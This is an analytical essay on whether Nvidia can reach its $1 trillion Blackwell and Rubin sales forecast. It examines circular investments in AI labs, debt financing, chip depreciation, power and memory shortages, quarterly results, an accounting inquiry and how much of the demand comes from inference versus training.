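Critics object that Nvidia pays for some of its own demand. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money renting computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys $10 billion of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales and owns shares in the AI company. This is an ordinary investment if the AI company prospers, but if it fails, the shares lose their value at the same time as the customer disappears.

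The largest plan of this kind involved OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems drawing at least 10 gigawatts. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, perhaps a third of what the racks would cost. The companies never completed the deal in that form, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

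Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to a similar purchase, starting with one gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The two investments total at most $40 billion, or 5 per cent of the roughly $800 billion in sales that Nvidia still needed to meet the forecast when Huang gave it.

Nvidia has since taken on much larger obligations. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, while the headline gives $390 billion. If the smaller figure covers only suppliers, Nvidia has committed $150 billion to customers, or 19 per cent of the $800 billion. Some of that may be guarantees, which cost Nvidia nothing unless a customer gets into financial trouble, but they would still mean that Nvidia had made some sales possible by taking on the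 risk itself.

The usual reply is that people outside this circle are paying for AI, and Anthropic's accounts support it. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million. Nvidia's $10 billion would be 7 per cent of the money Anthropic has raised, most of which Anthropic has not spent. Some of Anthropic's customers may be start-ups paying with investors' money, but Nvidia's investment seems unlikely to account for much of Anthropic's $81 billion in annualised revenue. The objection is stronger for OpenAI, whose revenue has stalled while its commitments remain very large.

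### Borrowing

The Bank of England addressed the wider problem in its *Financial Stability Report* in late November 2026. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). That is over 40 per cent of the capital spending they were on course for as of February, although some of the borrowing may serve other purposes. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the expected profits.

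Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to pay for capacity for Anthropic that involves $35.5 billion of notes in three classes, structured to stay off the balance sheet. Arrangements like this make such financing hard to follow. Broadcom would support the residual value (what the equipment is still worth when a lease ends) behind the senior notes. Lenders who ask for that protection are evidently unsure how long AI chips will keep their value.

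Borrowing lets customers buy chips years before the revenue arrives, which helps Nvidia reach Huang's forecast of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But it also means that higher interest rates or a loss of confidence among lenders could cut orders even while AI use is still growing.

### How long a chip earns its keep

A chip's useful life strongly affects the cost of inference because most of the spending is upfront. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated that a Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million and that a one-gigawatt site can hold 3,557 of them, according to 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The racks cost $32.3 billion in total, and the land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost about $15 billion. Electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

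Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years of use. With a life of L years for the racks and 15 years for everything else, the site costs

$32.3 billion ÷ L + $1 billion + $1.3 billion

a year, leaving out interest and staff. Suppose the site sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year, a little under half of what Huang claimed a gigawatt of Vera Rubin could produce.

| Life of the racks | Racks, per year | Total cost per year | Cost per million tokens |
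|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | $0.77 |
| 4 years | $8.1 billion | $10.4 billion | $1.04 |
| 3 years | $10.8 billion | $13.1 billion | $1.31 |

Halving the life from six years to three raises the cost of a token by 70 per cent. With a six-year life, doubling the electricity price would raise it by only 17 per cent.

Huang argued that Nvidia's chips have long useful lives because its systems can do many kinds of work and because rental prices for its Ampere chips were rising. An analyst at Constellation Research, however, left GTC expecting "serious depreciation with AI advancing this quickly".

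Nvidia's claim of a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over Blackwell helps the analyst's case, and Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports that the company promises a similar cut in the cost per token. If the gain holds for ordinary work and competition pushes the token price down to the $0.77 in the table, a one-gigawatt Blackwell site producing one quadrillion tokens a year would earn $770 million. That is less than its $1.3 billion electricity bill, so its owner would do better to switch it off, however many applications it could run.

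The tenfold figure probably overstates the gain for most work. Bernstein says the new rack performs 3.5 times as many eight-bit operations per second as a Blackwell rack. If the gain in tokens per megawatt were threefold, the Blackwell site would earn about $2.6 billion at the same token price. It would be worth running but would recover little of its purchase cost. Old systems also won't become unprofitable until the token price falls, and they can stay profitable for years while chips are scarce, as the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 suggests they were.

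Long contracts move some of this risk to the tenant. At the low end of Cape Fear Advisors' range, a five-year contract pays $10 billion a year per gigawatt. The Vera Rubin site costs about $8.8 billion a year if its racks are worth nothing after five years, and interest at 7 per cent would add $3.3 billion in the first year. An owner paid at the low rate therefore needs the racks to keep earning after year five. An owner paid nearly $20 billion a year could recover the investment even if Huang is wrong about the racks' long life, as long as the tenant keeps paying.

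Bernstein's figures also weaken Huang's argument about free chips. Bernstein estimates that an empty one-gigawatt site costs $15 billion, compared with Huang's $40 billion, and that a complete Blackwell site, including computers, costs about $40.5 billion. If Bernstein is right, tokens from free chips would cost more than tokens from Nvidia's chips only if the free chips produced less than about 13 per cent as many tokens, rather than about a quarter.

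### Electricity and grid connections

The same estimates show roughly how many gigawatts the forecast requires. Vera Rubin racks cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting $15 billion from the total for a Blackwell site leaves about $25 billion per gigawatt for racks. Nvidia receives most of this money, but storage suppliers and rack assemblers take a share. The $800 billion still to come when Huang spoke would therefore buy at least 25 gigawatts of Vera Rubin or 31 gigawatts of Blackwell.

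Running constantly at full power, sites of that size would use 220 to 275 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook* projects that all the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Equipment sold through 2027 would thus account for about half of the growth that the agency expects over five years. This is possible, though with little margin, if much of the growth comes early, if actual use stays below full power, or if owners replace old racks with new ones.

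The delay is often in connecting to the grid. A grid operator has to make sure its lines and power stations can carry the load, and may have to build new ones before a site can open. The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and it does not expect all of them to go ahead. Companies can avoid this wait by generating power on site. Anthropic plans to use gas-powered data centres, but it will bear the fuel costs and warns of risks with the pipelines.

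A lack of power affects Nvidia's sales after a delay. Nvidia can sell systems to a customer whose site is not ready, but a customer with racks in storage will eventually stop ordering more. There was little sign of that in November. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) reports that hyperscalers had brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell needed.

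### Memory and packaging

Shortages of parts limit Nvidia directly. The energy agency lists memory and chip packaging among the items in short supply. Packaging here means mounting the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a densely wired base, so that data can move between them fast enough. Few factories can do this to the required standard, and customers cannot use the processors and memory until they are packaged.

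Memory has become a large part of a rack's cost. Bernstein estimates that memory and storage cost $3.2 million per Vera Rubin rack, up from about $2 million at earlier prices. It expects the price of the newest high-bandwidth memory to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. A rack's 72 GPUs hold about 20,700 gigabytes, so that increase alone would add about $750,000 per rack, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein also warns that a shortage of LPDDR, the low-power memory that Nvidia places beside its CPUs, could limit expansion.

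These shortages can make demand look stronger while holding sales down. If customers want $500 billion of systems in a year and Nvidia can get parts for only $400 billion worth, it sells $400 billion. The queue lengthens and rental prices rise, but neither adds to Nvidia's revenue that year.

Higher prices can bring Nvidia more revenue from the same number of racks, which makes $1 trillion easier to reach, though customers get less computing for their money. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the cost of memory on to its customers, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

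Nvidia has tried to secure parts by ordering far ahead. Kerravala reports that, according to Kress, its supply agreements now run to the end of the decade. These agreements make it less likely that a shortage will keep Nvidia from meeting the forecast, but they leave it with more to lose if demand falls, because it has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and cannot cut its costs as fast as customers can cut their orders.

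## Nvidia's sales since the forecast

Nvidia has sold more than it expected to despite a shortage of parts. In the three quarters it has reported since Huang's keynote, revenue beat the company's guidance by 5 per cent, then 6 per cent, then 7 per cent.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Guidance | Revenue | Data-centre revenue | Revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (to April 2026) | $78 billion | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | 85% |
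| Second (to July 2026) | $91 billion | $96.2 billion | $89 billion | 106% |
| Third (to October 2026) | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 103% |
| Fourth (to January 2027) | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% | Not yet reported | Not yet reported | 91% at the midpoint |

The fourth quarter has an extra week, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes, so Nvidia's guidance suggests slower growth than it seems to. Nvidia expects about $9.3 billion a week over the 14 weeks, up 4 per cent from $8.9 billion in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 18 to 20 per cent in each of the previous three quarters. If Nvidia beat its guidance by 7 per cent again, weekly revenue would rise by about 12 per cent.

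Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after the third quarter had ended, and Kress served as interim chief executive until the board reinstated Huang later that month.

### The $1 trillion on later earnings calls

Nvidia repeated its March forecast on its next earnings call, in May, with the amount, products and period unchanged. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said efforts to increase supply gave the company "full confidence" in $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through calendar 2027. When an analyst asked what might add to that total, Huang's answer included a growing share of the computing behind leading models and sales of stand-alone Vera CPUs, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*.

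In August, Kress told investors that she expected Nvidia's total revenue to rise by about 70 per cent in fiscal 2028. This put revenue $100 billion above what analysts had expected, Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Kress said that the outlook was supply-constrained and that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If she meant that revenue would double, customers wanted considerably more than Nvidia planned to deliver, as Huang had predicted. However, customers' forecasts are not orders and may overstate demand during a shortage.

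Investors wondered whether Nvidia would drop the 70 per cent figure after Huang's resignation. Kress raised it to 75 per cent on the November call (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). She repeated the new figure at a UBS conference on 1 December and pointed out that it also applied to a larger fiscal 2027 base (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). In August, that base might have been about $405 billion, assuming $120 billion for the fourth quarter, which put the fiscal 2028 outlook at roughly $690 billion. The outlook is now about $740 billion.

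### Adding up three fiscal years

Reported sales and guidance for the three fiscal years come to almost $1.4 trillion. The data-centre column below assumes that data centres keep their third-quarter share of revenue, about 93 per cent.

| Period | Company revenue | Data-centre revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $216 billion | $194 billion | Reported |
| Fiscal 2027, first three quarters | $294 billion | $272 billion | Reported |
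| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter | $130 billion | $121 billion | Guidance |
| Fiscal 2028 | $741 billion | $689 billion | Guidance of 75% growth |
| Total | $1,381 billion | $1,276 billion | |

Only $466 billion of the data-centre total is reported sales. But if the fourth quarter goes as planned, data-centre revenue would need to grow by about 5 per cent in fiscal 2028, rather than 75 per cent, for the total to reach $1 trillion.

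Huang's definition is narrower than data-centre revenue, and Nvidia's regular accounts do not show how much to subtract. They divide data-centre revenue by type of customer and into computing and networking, but not by chip generation. The company sometimes gives a figure for one product on a call. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

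The data-centre total exceeds $1 trillion by about $275 billion, so the excluded sales would have to be larger than that for Nvidia to miss the forecast. Some of them can be estimated:

- **January 2028.** Fiscal 2028 runs 30 days past the end of calendar 2027. At the year's average rate, those days would bring in about $57 billion.
- **CPUs.** Nvidia expects about $20 billion of CPU sales in fiscal 2027 and more than twice as much in fiscal 2028. Huang said in May that the $20 billion was for stand-alone CPUs, although Kress described it as total CPU revenue. Subtracting all of it removes at least $60 billion.
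- **Rubin Ultra.** Vera Rubin took nearly a fifth of data-centre revenue in its first quarter. Suppose Rubin Ultra does the same in the third quarter of fiscal 2028 and doubles its share in the fourth. With data-centre revenue of about $185 billion in each quarter, it would bring in roughly $100 billion.

These deductions leave the total more than $50 billion above $1 trillion, before subtracting Groq systems, storage racks and Hopper. Nvidia is therefore on course to meet the forecast even under the strict definition, but by a much smaller margin than with the full $1.38 trillion total. A faster switch to Rubin Ultra could eliminate that margin.

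China adds little to the total. Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its guidance, and Hopper chips shipped there brought in less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

### Questions about the accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission is in the early stages of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP article carried by The New Indian Express, summarises both reports. The Journal could not establish what the regulator was looking into, and the inquiry may end without charges.

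In a filing on 4 December, Nvidia told investors to stop relying on its earlier conclusion about its internal controls over financial reporting, according to *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief* (Gerut, 2026). The company said weaknesses in those controls had not caused a misstatement in past accounts, but that its third-quarter filing would be late. It is also re-examining whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with American rules, along with any effects on its accounting.

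None of this has changed the figures in the table so far. The data-centre total would fall below $1 trillion only if Nvidia had overstated its sales by a very large amount. Future sales are a more realistic concern, because Nvidia could lose some customers if it finds that restricted chips reached buyers barred from having them.

### What Nvidia said about inference

Nvidia has credited inference for its growth without measuring how much inference contributed. In the company's February results, Huang called Grace Blackwell "the king of inference today". In May, Kress said Nvidia had "capitalized on the inflection in inference demand" by increasing sales of Blackwell systems. She also described AI's progress from single answers to reasoning and then to agents, much as Huang had in March.

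On the same call, Kress described Grace Blackwell as the fastest system for training and said that OpenAI had trained and served GPT-5.5 on Blackwell. Sales of those chips are therefore consistent with demand for either training or inference. Kress attributed the build-out mainly to the adoption of AI products and the continuing move of existing work, such as search and advertising, to GPUs. That move does not depend on agents.

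By August, Kress was saying that the leading AI laboratories had "extraordinary demand for training and inference compute". Nvidia again mentioned both training and inference in November. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company does not report revenue from the two separately. Nvidia's estimate that inference brought in about 40 per cent of data-centre revenue dates from 2024.

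In May, Nvidia began dividing its data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and all other customers, including smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and governments. The split shows little about how much revenue comes from inference, because both groups train and run models. Nvidia also seems to have since moved about $5 billion of first-quarter sales into the hyperscale category. It originally reported hyperscale revenue of $38 billion for that quarter, but then reported $49 billion for the second quarter and growth of 13 per cent, which implies about $43 billion for the first.

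### Higher revenue per system

Revenue can grow faster than the number of systems if each system costs more. Kress said in August that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt had risen from roughly $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

This matters more for fiscal 2028 than for the growth so far. Blackwell already made up most of Nvidia's data-centre sales in late 2025, and Vera Rubin did not ship in quantity until August 2026, so most of the growth in between probably came from selling more equipment. For example, Kress expected the smaller AI clouds to increase their installed capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 gigawatts would be worth $125 billion to Nvidia. Customers were also buying more equipment to go with each GPU. In the first quarter, networking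 revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, while computing revenue rose 77 per cent.

The switch from Blackwell to Vera Rubin could account for most of Nvidia's revenue growth in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and only Vera Rubin in fiscal 2028, its revenue per gigawatt would rise by 60 per cent. It could then increase revenue by 75 per cent while supplying only 9 per cent more gigawatts. The actual increase in gigawatts should be larger, because sales in both years include both generations.

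A customer who pays more for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin also gets far more computing, so this growth is compatible with Huang's argument. Price increases that only cover the cost of memory, however, add revenue without adding any tokens. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the fourth quarter, then recover to between 72 and 73 per cent in fiscal 2028 as price increases take effect. If costs stayed at their fourth-quarter level, a price increase of only about 4 per cent would produce that recovery. Nvidia expects memory to become still more expensive, so the actual increase is probably larger, but it is unlikely to explain much of a 75 per cent rise in revenue.

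### Advance buying and Nvidia's credit

Some customers are ordering far ahead. Amazon's cloud business agreed to install another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. The amount customers owe Nvidia rose from 45 days' worth of sales in the first quarter to 60 in the second, which the company attributed to longer payment terms for large orders shipping over several quarters. Price increases planned for early fiscal 2028 give buyers another reason to take delivery sooner, although the shortage limits how much they can get.

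Nvidia records revenue from an order only when it ships the equipment, so early orders would inflate sales mainly if customers were stockpiling chips they did not yet use. Kress said in May that H100 rental prices had risen 20 per cent since the start of the year, and in August that every cloud provider was using all its Nvidia chips. Rising rents make it unlikely that many chips are idle, but the chips in use may be training models rather than running inference.

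Nvidia is also helping some customers pay. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories. It was preparing to provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing at one of them, and it had begun guaranteeing minimum revenue to some smaller cloud companies so they could borrow. Kress expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to contribute roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028. That would be about $185 billion on the current outlook.

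Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but said that the laboratories' own customers were driving demand and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to others if a laboratory failed. The second point is weaker because a large laboratory would be most likely to fail when demand was weak everywhere. Without that $185 billion, the data-centre total would still be about $1.09 trillion, but deducting the excluded products could then take it below the forecast.

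### Data that would identify the cause

Nvidia's customers have most of the information needed to tell these explanations apart. Nvidia could supply some of it, but Blackwood notes that the company did not give a shipment count or an average system price for Vera Rubin.

| Possible cause of higher sales | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More inference for customers | Chip-hours spent serving users, and the revenue from them |
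| More training and research | Chip-hours spent on training runs and experiments |
| Higher revenue per system | Systems shipped and their average price |
| Advance buying | Share of delivered systems that are running, and how busy they are |
| Nvidia's financial support | Sales to customers that rely on its investments or guarantees |

Chip-hours would be the most useful of these, but only if companies reported reinforcement learning separately, because much of that training consists of inference.

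Sales of Groq systems would be easier to interpret, because Nvidia sells that hardware only for inference. In August, Nvidia expected to ship the first rack-scale version in volume later that quarter, starting with the cloud company Nebius. Strong sales would be good evidence of demand for very fast inference. Demand for inference as a whole could be strong even if Groq systems sold poorly, since Huang advised customers with mostly high-throughput work to buy only Vera Rubin.
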